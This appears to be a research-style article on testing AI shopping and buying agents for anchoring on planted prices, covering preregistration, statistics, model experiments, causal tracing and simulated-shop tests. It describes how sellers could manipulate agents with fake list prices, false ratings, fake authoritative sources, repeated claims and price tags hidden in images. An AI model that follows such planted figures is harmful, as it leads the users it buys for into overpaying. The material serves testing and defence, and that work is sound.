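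The wide range is also weaker evidence about the models than it may seem. Each index covers one question put to one model in one setup, so some of the extreme values are probably noise. The versions with and without outliers use the same answers, so there are at most 1,215 separate sets of answers. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. The demonstration does show that a buyer or auditor can learn very little from a single index when the setup is unexplained.

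### Rules for an honest test

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publicly committing to the design and analysis before collecting data. For the chair agent, the plan would list the exact model version and settings, the full text the agent will see, the products, the planted numbers, the number of runs, the main index and the rules for handling unusable answers. Testers can still try things out first, but should report how many earlier versions they tried and on which models. If the design may change partway through, they should specify the conditions in the plan, such as switching to less familiar products if the agent already knows the exact prices.

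Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low price makes it easy to keep trying until something works. This seems right, both for a researcher who may be looking for a striking bias and for a company that may prefer to find none because it wants to release its agent. Even with preregistration, a dishonest tester could run everything first and register only the version that gave the desired result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter protocol, in which researchers fix the procedure on current models and then run the deciding test on the first eligible model released afterwards. A company could do the same each time it updates the model behind its agent.

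The analysis should treat each product as the unit. A test with 40 products and 20 runs per version doesn't provide 800 independent results, because runs on the same product have a lot in common. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this overlap, using 99 programming problems that 16 models attempted five times each. Treating all the runs as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. More runs on the same problems could narrow the correct intervals by at most 23%.

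Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to find the opposite, that averaging over repeated runs often helps a great deal. This is because Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancelled out and the randomness between runs made up more of what was left. A test of planted numbers is also a paired comparison, since the tester subtracts two estimates for the same product. The tester calculates a separate index for each product, so it doesn't matter that a desk may cost six times as much as a chair.

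However, the index itself may vary between products. With N products and R runs per version, the standard error of the average index is

√[(variance between products + variance of the index from single runs / R) / N].

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the index varies between products with a standard deviation of 0.2, and randomness between runs adds 0.07 when there is one run per version (the $14 from above, divided by the $200 between the two numbers). With 40 products and one run each, the standard error is 0.034. Twenty runs each reduce it only to 0.032, while 80 products with one run each reduce it to 0.024. If the index hardly varied between products, more runs would help much more. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to find out which case applies. (An agent that will only ever buy one kind of chair is an exception,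 because the tester then has no need to generalise to other products.)

The tester should report every variant, including those without an effect. According to Bose, a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models found that, for most biases, prompt wording caused more of the uncertainty than statistical variation did. A result from one wording may not hold for another. If the plan lists six page layouts, the report should give an index for each, because an average alone could hide the one layout that a seller would choose.

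Errors in extracting estimates from the agent's answers can look like anchoring. Suppose the agent writes that the magazine's price is $300 but a fair price is $150, and the tester's program records the first dollar amount it finds. If this happens in 10% of runs with each number, the average estimates will be $165 and $145, and the index will be 0.10 even though the agent's estimate was always $150. It helps to have the agent put its estimate in a separate field, and to save the full answers and check a sample by hand.

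Missing answers can also distort the result. In one of Bose's experiments, on dividing points between groups, the program at first counted refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the refusals contained curly ones. The model had refused almost a quarter of the time in one condition. If a buying agent declines to give an estimate whenever a planted price looks suspicious, and the tester drops those runs, only the runs in which it accepted the price will remain. The tester should report the share of refusals and unreadable answers for each version of the page.

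The tester also needs a rule for outliers. In Bose's anchoring experiment, 3 to 4% of the estimates for invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above the number in the prompt, so Bose used medians. Such answers have little effect on a median, but a median would also show no shift for an agent that copies the planted number in 30% of runs. The tester can avoid both problems by reporting the median and the share of runs in which the decision changed.

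## Which estimates move and which do not

An agent may estimate hundreds of quantities, and testing each one carefully would be slow and expensive. Controlled experiments on language models can help testers choose where to start. They suggest that the shift depends heavily on how much the model already knows about the quantity and on what the planted number appears to refer to. Most of these experiments use short factual questions rather than product pages, so testers shouldn't expect the same indices from an agent.

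### Comparison questions and passing numbers

For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions with the help of the model DeepSeek-R1 and looked up the answers by hand. They avoided facts that models had probably memorised, so they asked, for example, how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter rather than how tall it is.

In sixty of the questions, the model first answers whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, and then estimates the quantity in the same conversation. One is about the water that avocado growers use worldwide each year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the two numbers for comparison are 3.65 and 10.85. The other forty questions follow a sentence with an irrelevant number. For example, a sentence about 939 socks in a drawer comes before a question about how many billion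 trees grow in the Amazon rainforest (the true value is 390).

Huang and colleagues asked most of their eleven models each version of a question 100 times. For the comparison questions, they calculated an anchoring index from the median answers. For the irrelevant numbers, they calculated the relative change, which is the difference between the answers with and without the number, divided by the answer without it. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and either the index was above 0.4 or the relative change was above 0.2.

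| Model | Index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Relative change, irrelevant numbers | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% |
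| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% |

In eight of the eleven models, irrelevant numbers anchored the answers to fewer questions than comparisons did, and the gap was widest in some of the larger models. The exceptions were the two smallest models and Falcon3-7B. All three gave unusable answers to at least a tenth of the comparison questions, so their figures are less reliable.

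Questions with irrelevant numbers counted as anchored less often, even though their criterion was much easier to meet, which makes the result stronger. The avocado question counts only if the median answers after the high and low numbers differ by more than 2.88 billion cubic metres, or 42% of the true value. The Eiffel Tower question follows an irrelevant sentence about 514 phone notifications. The tower shrinks by 15 cm, so if the model gets that right without the number, a change of just over 3 cm is enough. That is about 0.6% of the distance from 15 to 514.

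The averages in the table probably overstate the pull. The relative change counts movement in either direction, so it includes ordinary variation between runs. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 10%, two runs without any added number will differ by about 11% on average, which is as much as GPT-4o's figure for irrelevant numbers. Huang and colleagues also took the absolute value of the index, so an estimate that moves away from the added number raises the average instead of lowering it.

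They explain the difference between the two types of question by saying that a model connects an irrelevant number less strongly to the quantity it is estimating. This is plausible, but the questions differ in several other ways. The comparison numbers have the same unit as the answer and lie between half and twice the true value, and the model has to respond to them before estimating. The number of socks has none of these properties, so it's hard to tell which of them matters most.

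AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), separates plausible numbers from irrelevant ones across different pathways into the prompt, according to Jhang. A tester can apply the same idea to the office chairs by putting a price of $300 in the user's request, on the seller's page, in a tool's output and in the agent's saved notes, and measuring a separate index for each. Even if a developer has trained the agent to distrust web pages, that training may not extend to a note in its own memory.

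### Known facts and invented quantities

Huang and colleagues deliberately left out familiar facts, but Bose included them in an experiment on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One set of questions covered the sort of general knowledge used in textbook anchoring experiments. The other had the same structure but asked about commodities Bose had invented, so the model couldn't have learned about them in training.

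The median anchoring index was 0.000 on the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities, so for the invented quantities the model returned roughly the number it had read. Bose puts the typical human index at about 0.49.

Each set of questions ran under six conditions, with 150 to 160 usable answers in each. The system prompt either described the task as routine estimation or told the model that it was taking part in a study on anchoring bias. It also gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none. The index for known facts stayed at zero in all six conditions. For invented quantities, with no personality, naming the bias raised the index slightly, from 0.951 to 1.010. In the routine version of the task, the sceptical personality lowered it only from 0.951 to 0.901. Describing an agent as sceptical and independent-minded may therefore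 not protect it.

The high index for invented quantities doesn't prove a bias, since it may be rational to use the only number available. A clearer difference from people is that Bose's model either ignored the number or adopted it, while people who know something about a quantity still move part of the way towards an anchor. However, Bose had no questions on which the model had partial knowledge, so the experiment may have missed cases where the model also moves part of the way.

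That range is probably the most important one for a buying agent. The agent can estimate the price of a typical office chair fairly well because its training text contained many prices, but that text may include nothing about a particular chair released last month. Prices also change after training ends, so the agent's estimate can be out of date even for a familiar product.

Huang and colleagues report intermediate averages, which don't show how much the shift varies between questions. DeepSeek-R1's index of 0.278 could come from a moderate shift on every question, or from copying the number it was shown on some questions and ignoring it on the rest. If an agent does the latter, a test on a small sample of products could easily miss the ones for which it copies the number.

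The median shift of zero for known facts also calls for some caution, because it comes from a single model and the median could be zero even if a large minority of the items shifted. However, Bose notes that Pagliaro's study of eight models also found weak anchoring on factual quantities.

### Confidence protects even a wrong answer

Whether a planted number moves a model's estimate depends more on how confident the model is in its answer than on whether that answer is right. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. Two were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Two had further training to follow instructions, and two were "distilled" models, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

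Owusu and Feldman took 50 factual questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and put an irrelevant number before each. For example, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on either 64 or 79, then asked how old Gandhi was when he died. They supplied nine ages from 64 to 79 and calculated the probability the model gave to each, rather than having it write an answer.

They measure certainty as the probability of the model's most probable answer when there is no slot machine. They measure the shift as half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities, which is the share of probability that moves from some answers to others. If the number 79 raises the probability of that age from 10% to 25%, and the other eight ages lose 15 percentage points between them, the shift is 0.15.

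When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the shift was about 0.04 smaller. Among models with the same certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference (p = .48). The slot machine moved a model's estimate about as little when the model was certain of the wrong age as when it was certain of the right one. The main results also held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the test to 99 questions.

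Part of this may be arithmetic. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and an irrelevant number always lowers the log-odds of the model's original answer by 1. If that answer started at 50%, it falls to 27%. If it started at 95%, it falls only to about 87%. The same change in log-odds therefore moves the probability much less when the model is confident, even if the model has no special way of resisting irrelevant numbers. Whether it has one hardly matters for predicting which estimates will move.

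A tester can measure certainty without knowing the true answer. If the model's provider doesn't release probabilities, the spread of 20 blind estimates is a rough substitute. A narrow spread is poor evidence that an estimate is accurate, but accuracy doesn't predict the shift here. An agent that estimates $150 in every run for a chair that costs $110 would probably keep that estimate after seeing an irrelevant number, and overpay anyway. It is less clear whether a false market price would change the estimate, because Owusu and Feldman tested only irrelevant numbers.

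Comparing certainty between products is safer than comparing it between models. Within each of the six models, greater certainty went with smaller shifts, although the evidence was marginal for the Qwen base model. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two base models, the relationship almost disappeared, perhaps because 80% certainty didn't mean the same thing in both. The tester should therefore measure the spreads again after a change of model.

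High numbers also caused larger shifts than low ones, especially when the model was moderately certain. In the models trained to follow instructions, high numbers moved the estimate in the expected direction 78% to 86% of the time. Low numbers did so only 50% to 64% of the time, not much better than chance. If this holds for prices, a seller who plants a high figure has an advantage over a rival who plants a low one.

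This finding may not hold for an agent that writes its own estimate, because the nine fixed answers limited how far an estimate could go in either direction. It still makes sense to test high numbers first if the main worry is overpaying.

### Where the number seems to come from

On a real page, a planted price will often come with a source, such as a trade magazine or another customer. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much the wording of an attribution affects a model, though with sentences rather than numbers. Jhang used 240 pairs of a description and a hypothesis, each with one added sentence that supported the hypothesis and one that weakened it. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The model gave the probability of the hypothesis with and without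 the added sentence, in separate calls. The prompt introduced the sentence as something either "you learned" or "someone said".

The main test covered 15 configurations (models with particular settings), including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In every one, the probability moved in the right direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. In 13 of them, it moved 2.0 to 8.9 points further after "you learned" than after "someone said". The exceptions were gpt-oss-120B and a small Qwen model.

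The models discounted hearsay, but often not by much. For one version of Qwen3, the average movement was 18.7 points and the difference between the wordings was only 3.8 points, so an anonymous remark kept most of its influence. Some of the differences were below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of interest. These questions have no human benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models moved too much or too little.

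"Someone said" also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often, at least in the seven configurations for which Jhang describes this. The average is therefore smaller partly because reversals offset normal updates. Similarly, if an anonymous claim that a price is $300 raises some estimates and lowers others, the average index may be close to 0 even though the claim changes many individual decisions. A tester who tries several attributions should report how often the estimate moved away from the number.

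A planted number may shift an estimate more when it comes from a source that looks respectable than when it is introduced with "you learned". Jhang describes an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media. That preference reversed when the less credible claim appeared several times. A seller who can't imitate a trade magazine might therefore get a similar result by repeating a false price in several reviews. Jhang also describes an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which models were close to chance at recognising reliable sources and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Neither experiment measured an anchoring index, but both support including a fake official source and a repeated anonymous claim in the test.

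The wording right next to the number can also matter. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), six models that can read images each scored 700 images. Each image appeared six times, each time with a different number from 0 to 10 embedded in it. Depending on the model, the embedded number accounted for 18% to 77% of the variation in the scores. It had the strongest effect when it looked like a score for the image, as in "Score: 8/10", where one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, copied the 8. The effect was generally weakest when the number appeared as other people's opinion.

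These percentages depend on how much the images differed, so they aren't comparable with an anchoring index. But they show that a number can have an effect without appearing in a page's text. If a shopping agent looks at product photos, the tester should try a price tag inside a photo, where a text-only filter won't find it. The wording result also suggests presenting the number in the form the agent will use for its answer, such as "Fair price: $300".

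### Following the number through the model

All of these experiments compare outputs. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look for the parts of the model through which the number affects the answer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer it has a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers representing what the model has computed about that token so far. A component called attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result.

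Huang and colleagues used a method called causal tracing on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They chose six comparison questions and four irrelevant-number questions on which the model had shown anchoring. The method has three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the whole question, including the anchor, and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens they are interested in, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. The model's prediction changes because it has lost some of this information.
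3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, for one token in one layer. If the prediction moves back towards the clean one, the restored state carried information that the model used.

They measured the distance between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. If the noise creates a distance of 2.0 and restoring one state reduces it to 0.5, that state gets a score of 1.5. Repeating the restoration for every chosen token and layer produces a map of where the information matters.

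On the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had a clear effect through the attention components, but only before the middle layers. They were no more important than the subject of the second question. The model's own answer of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered, which is evidence against the idea that the model first picks a direction and then fits its estimate to it. Irrelevant numbers had a weaker effect, which also rarely reached the upper layers.

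Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens while the model is still combining tokens into words and simple phrases. But the map shows only when the information leaves the anchor's own token, and the number could influence the calculation long after that. Attention copies information from one token to another, so by the middle layers the anchor's value may already have moved to the position where the model writes its answer. Restoring the original token's state would then have no effect, even if later layers were still using the number.

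*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) looks at the routes between a model's components. In this kind of work, researchers treat the model as a network whose nodes are the attention and feed-forward components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. They score the nodes or edges by how much the anchor's effect depends on them, then check whether a small set with high scores reproduces the effect without the rest. They call such a set a circuit.

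The study covered Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Circuits made of edges, the connections between components, reproduced the anchoring signal more faithfully than circuits made of whole components. This may be because a component that handles anchors also does many other things, which selecting a single connection can leave out. Within a model, the circuit for low numbers also worked well for high ones, so the two probably share much of the same route. Owusu and Feldman found different strengths for high and low numbers in models of this size, which is compatible with a shared route if it carries one signal more strongly than the other.

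Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions, so a developer who weakened the anchoring circuit in one version would have to check again after any further training.

Interventions like these are better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers change one part of the model and observe what happens to the prediction. But the researchers can't tell from them whether the model was wrong to use the number. An agent that uses a genuine market price also has to carry it from the page to its estimate, and may do so along the same connections. Cutting them might therefore make the agent ignore good evidence as well as planted numbers. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the intervention with genuine prices and see whether the estimates got worse.

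The method also can't be used by a company that accesses a closed model through an API, because the company can't inspect hidden states and can only test outputs. The model's written reasoning, if the provider shows it, can hint at anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its reasoning on the questions where Huang and colleagues found anchoring than on the others. A mention is worth checking but doesn't prove anchoring, since a model may also mention a number in order to reject it. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily protect against anchoring either, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no reduction in anchoring when the reasoning was longer.

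### Choosing the first tests

A tester can begin by collecting about 20 blind estimates for each of a sample of products the agent buys, then ranking the products by how much their estimates vary relative to the average. If nearly all the estimates for a standard office chair are between $140 and $160, while those for a custom reception desk range from $1,800 to $4,500, the desk should rank above the chair. Products for which the model's training data is likely to be missing or out of date should also rank near the top, even if their estimates vary little. These include new releases, local services and anything whose price has changed sharply since training.

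For these products, the tester should start with the version of a planted number that seems most likely to shift the estimate. For the desk, this could be a market price of $4,200, in the same currency and form as the agent's answer, with a trade magazine as its source. This price is high but within the range of the agent's own guesses. An absurd price such as $40,000 is a useful extra test, but a sceptical reader would dismiss it, so a null result would be weak evidence that the agent resists planted numbers. If $4,200 shifts the estimate, the tester can replace the magazine with an anonymous reviewer, and then move the number to a product code, to see how much of the shift remains.

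Purchases that are both uncertain and close to the agent's decision threshold should get the most test runs, because even a small shift can change the decision.

The test should also include a few familiar products with narrow spreads. Much of the evidence for this ranking comes from small or older models answering trivia, so the ranking may not hold for a current agent reading a long page. If the chair's estimate moves as much as the desk's, the tester should drop the ranking and draw products at random from everything the agent buys.

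## Testing an agent that buys or negotiates

A buying agent searches, opens pages, estimates prices, compares products and pays. A planted number may affect any of these steps, or its effect may disappear before the agent pays. The tester therefore needs to run the whole agent in a shop where it can't spend real money, and measure how often its choices change and how much those changes would cost.

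### Building the shop

A tester can build a copy of a shop or alter a website's pages before they reach the agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ABxLab that takes the second approach. When the agent opens a page, ABxLab intercepts it, changes a price or rating or adds a sentence, then sends the agent the altered page and records what it does. Because ABxLab edits the page's underlying code, it can turn any existing website into a test shop, according to the MIT Media Lab. The tester has to change a figure everywhere it appears, including the search results and the cart, or the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the figure.

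For the office chairs, the tester could set up two listings for the same chair, with the same warranty and delivery terms. One seller charges $150 and the other $165. The tester then adds a crossed-out price of $250 to the $165 listing and changes nothing else. If the agent buys from the more expensive seller, the company overpays by $15 a chair, or $3,000 on 200 chairs. Both listings use the same chair because, if the chairs were different, the agent might be right to choose the more expensive one.

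The tester also needs runs without the crossed-out price, because agents often make mistakes in ordinary shops too. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents failed nearly half the time in a test by Visa. Suppose the chair agent buys the $165 listing in 10% of runs without the crossed-out price and in 35% of runs with it. The planted number then raises that rate by 25 percentage points, at an expected cost of 0.25 × $3,000 = $750 per order.

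Both sets of runs must use the same model, since models differ in how much they spend even without planted numbers. In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of hotel-booking agents, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, from the same 3,600 pairs of listings. A new version of a model can also behave differently from the old one, so *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) covers three model families at two dates, August and December 2025.

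### Rotating the positions

The order in which an agent sees products can influence its choice more than anything a seller writes. In one set of ABxLab trials, each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs. GPT-4.1 Nano was 88.8 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35.4 points less likely to. If the listing with the crossed-out price always came first, the tester would conclude that the crossed-out price makes GPT-4.1 Nano more likely to choose a product and Claude 3.5 Haiku less likely to, even if neither model had used it.

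To prevent this, each of the two chair sellers should have the higher price and the crossed-out figure in half of the runs, and each should come first in half of the runs. The tester should use the four resulting arrangements equally often. The tester should also report the results for each position, because an agent that always buys from the first listing will choose each seller half the time, which looks like indifference in the average. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option in about 97% of trials.

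A real search page has more than two listings. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 sessions with five models and found that agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at lower reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The tester should use the same reasoning effort as the deployed agent and try the planted number at the top, middle and bottom of the page.

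### What ABxLab found

In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models from 2024 and 2025. They made 50 pairs of products from a simulated shop and asked each agent to add the better product in a pair to its cart. In the original pairs, the ratings were within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive product cost at most 50% more. A second set of pairs had equal ratings, and a third had equal ratings and equal prices. In some trials, they added one of ten sentences below a product's title, such as a claim that the product was a best seller.

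The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing a product for six of the models. The last row is for 30 people who chose between the original pairs.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
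| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – |

The price and rating effects are not anchoring, because both figures are relevant to the choice. An agent that picks the cheaper of two equally rated products is doing what most users would want. Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased, partly because the same differences had so little effect on people, but people who hardly use ratings or prices aren't necessarily choosing well. Their argument is stronger for ratings, which often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. An agent that lets a rating decide almost every choice is probably trusting it too much.

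This makes a false rating attractive to a seller, and even a small exaggeration may work. In a separate analysis, making one product twice as expensive as the other, or rating it a whole point higher, had only a modest influence on most agents' choices. Cherep and colleagues think small differences are enough to trigger a nearly all-or-nothing response. A tester should therefore try a false rating of 4.6 against a rival's 4.5, as well as larger exaggerations.

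When ABxLab made the prices equal, the preference for the originally cheaper product largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the agents had been responding to the displayed price rather than another feature of cheap products. A tester can check any figure on a page the same way, by making it equal for both products and seeing whether the preference goes away.

The added sentences were mostly claims without figures. The most effective one said the product was a top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. The next most effective was a buy-one-get-one-free offer, which has real value to a buyer who believes it. One sentence claimed more than 50,000 customers, which is a false relevant number if the seller invents it. None of the ten sentences contained an irrelevant number, so the last two columns of the table don't measure anchoring.

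The sentences had much larger effects when ratings and prices were equal. For GPT-5, the average effect rose from 13.4 to 53.3 points. When two products are otherwise equal, even weak evidence can reasonably decide the choice, so a test with closely matched products will probably overstate the effect in an ordinary shop. But a seller can create such a match deliberately by copying a rival's price, so it makes sense to test both matched and unmatched pairs.

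The user's request can also greatly change the effect of the added sentences. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect nearly vanished. When they said the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents almost always chose the product with the added sentence, and price and rating mostly stopped mattering. A tester should use the instructions the deployed agent will have, since a result from a vague request may not hold for a user on a tight budget.

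### Putting a price on a seller's sentence

The rate at which an agent chooses a product is a poor measure of influence once it is close to 100%. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, when both products cost the same, GPT-4o chose the one with an added sentence every time if the sentence was a strong popularity claim, and nearly every time if it was a neutral factual statement. To distinguish the two effects, the experiment raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the agent chose it only half the time. That price increase is the sentence's price-equivalent.

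The test used twelve pairs of products, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. The two products in each pair had the same rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one had an extra sentence and cost 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26% more than the other. The model made 24 choices for each pair at each price, six in each of the four arrangements of product and position.

The strong popularity claim described the product as a best-selling model with over 10,000 customers. For headphones, its price-equivalent was 12.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 17.1%. On a $130 pair, that is about $17. GPT-4o was therefore about as likely to recommend the headphones with the claim at $147 as the equivalent ones without it at $130. The figure falls between two tested prices because the method draws a straight line between them. If the model chose the product 55% of the time at a 12%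 premium and 20% of the time at 18%, for example, the line would cross 50% at

12 + (55 − 50) / (55 − 20) × 6 = 12.9%.

The price-equivalent differs from the average loss. If the claim worked equally well for a $150 chair, a seller could charge $19.35 more and still win half of the orders. An order for 200 chairs would then cost an extra $3,870 when the agent chose that seller, so the expected loss would be $1,935 per order. A seller might earn more by charging a smaller premium and winning more orders.

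Six of the conditions won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their effects differed when prices varied, with price-equivalents ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%. The weakest of the six was a claim that only a few items were left, for which GPT-4o would pay only about 1.6% more.

The popularity claims look at first like a test of numbers:

| Claim | Price-equivalent, GPT-4o, headphones |
|---|---|
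| A popular choice | 0.7% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% |

But the wording changes along with the number, and the big jump comes where "best-selling" first appears. To isolate the number's effect, a tester would have to change only the customer count. Even then, a higher price-equivalent wouldn't establish anchoring, because the count is also evidence of popularity, though false evidence if the seller made it up.

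Changing only the format of a number, such as restating a percentage as a fraction or a rating on a different scale, had no effect on what GPT-4o would pay for headphones (a price-equivalent of 0.0%). However, the model would pay 22.3% more when told that nine out of ten buyers keep the headphones than when told that one out of ten returns them, although the two statements contain the same information. This framing effect could come from the words "keep" and "return" as easily as from the numbers nine and one.

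A high price-equivalent can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the product with the strong popularity claim when it cost more than twice as much as the other. But when neither product had an added sentence and one cost 10% more, Nova Micro chose the more expensive one 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Testers should always run this control before comparing models.

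The exact percentages also call for some caution, because they varied with the test setup. For the strong popularity claim, the six pairs of headphones gave results from 10.0% to more than 26%, and rewording the task moved the strongest results by up to 8 points. The format of the product descriptions can also matter. For Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities instead of text, the same claim was worth 2.0% when the descriptions were ordinary text and 10.8% when they were structured data. Buying agents often get structured data from their tools. If the deployed agent does, the tester should present products in that format too.

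The main set of sentences didn't include a crossed-out list price, but the method would work for one. The tester would show a crossed-out $250 on one of two identical chairs and raise that chair's actual price until the agent chose each chair equally often. If that happened at $162, with the other chair at $150, the false list price would be worth $12 per chair to the seller.

### How much of a fake deal is the number?

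*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a Christmas shopping test of nine models over 6,156 runs. The agents bought a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. If the runs were split equally among the models, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

That is a high failure rate for an obviously fake deal, but it doesn't measure anchoring, because a purchase rate combines the effects of everything on the page. A deal can be fake because of an invented list price, which would be a false relevant number, or because of a countdown that restarts, a false endorsement or a product that doesn't exist. The buyer's loss also depends on what is fake, since someone who pays for a nonexistent chair loses the whole price rather than just the amount overpaid for a real one.

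A tester can separate the effect of an invented list price from that of a countdown by making four versions of the same offer at the same price. One is plain, one has the list price, one has the countdown, and one has both. Suppose the agent buys the plain offer in 10% of runs, the offer with the list price in 18%, the one with the countdown in 30%, and the one with both in 40%. The list price then adds 8 points on its own and 10 points alongside the countdown. Reporting only the 30-point difference between the plain offer and the one with both would attribute to the list price an effect that comes mostly from the countdown.

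Suspicious reference prices reach users through AI assistants. F-Secure's *Cozy Sweater Cold Scam* describes a conversation in which ChatGPT identified a sweater from a scam shop's advertisement and reported that it was on sale for $59.99, down from $199, with only six left. ChatGPT also mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card. If the shop never charged $199, ChatGPT passed a false but relevant number from the seller to the user. But we can't tell from one conversation, without a comparison, whether the $199 changed ChatGPT's own judgement of the price.

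### Prices without package sizes

An agent can also choose badly because it sees one true number and never looks up another. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which eight models shopped for coffee. The models had to request each piece of information separately, such as a package's price or weight. In some sessions, each request had a simulated cost of $10.

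With a vague goal and free information, the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per weight in 89% of sessions on average. With the $10 cost, this fell to 29%. When the goal specifically asked for the lowest price per weight, they chose it in 94% of sessions with free information and 83% with the cost. In the sessions with a vague goal and a cost, the models often didn't ask for the weight or the cents part of the price. Because prices aren't usually split into dollars and cents, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, and the models still sometimes didn't ask for the weight.

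Suppose one bag of coffee costs $9 for 250 grams and another costs $12 for 400 grams. The first works out at $36 per kilogram and the second at $30, so an agent that compares only the prices on the labels will choose the worse deal. The $9 price is true and relevant, but it is more prominent than the weight. The agent can make this mistake even if its estimate of a fair price hasn't moved towards any number, so the result isn't evidence of anchoring.

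This may not be a mistake, since an agent that treats the $10 as its user's money would be foolish to spend it to save a dollar or two on coffee. The experiment is better evidence that agents collect less information when they have to pay for it, and that giving them a specific goal largely prevents this. Real agents also face limits on time and tool calls, though these are harder to express in dollars.

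A seller could exploit this without writing anything false. For example, a supplier could quote $150 for a chair and put a $20 delivery charge on a separate page, while a rival quotes $160 with delivery included. An agent that never opens the delivery page would choose the first supplier and overpay by $10 per chair, or $2,000 on the order. The test log should include every page and field the agent opened, so the tester can tell whether the agent ignored a number or never saw it.

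### When the total doesn't match the items

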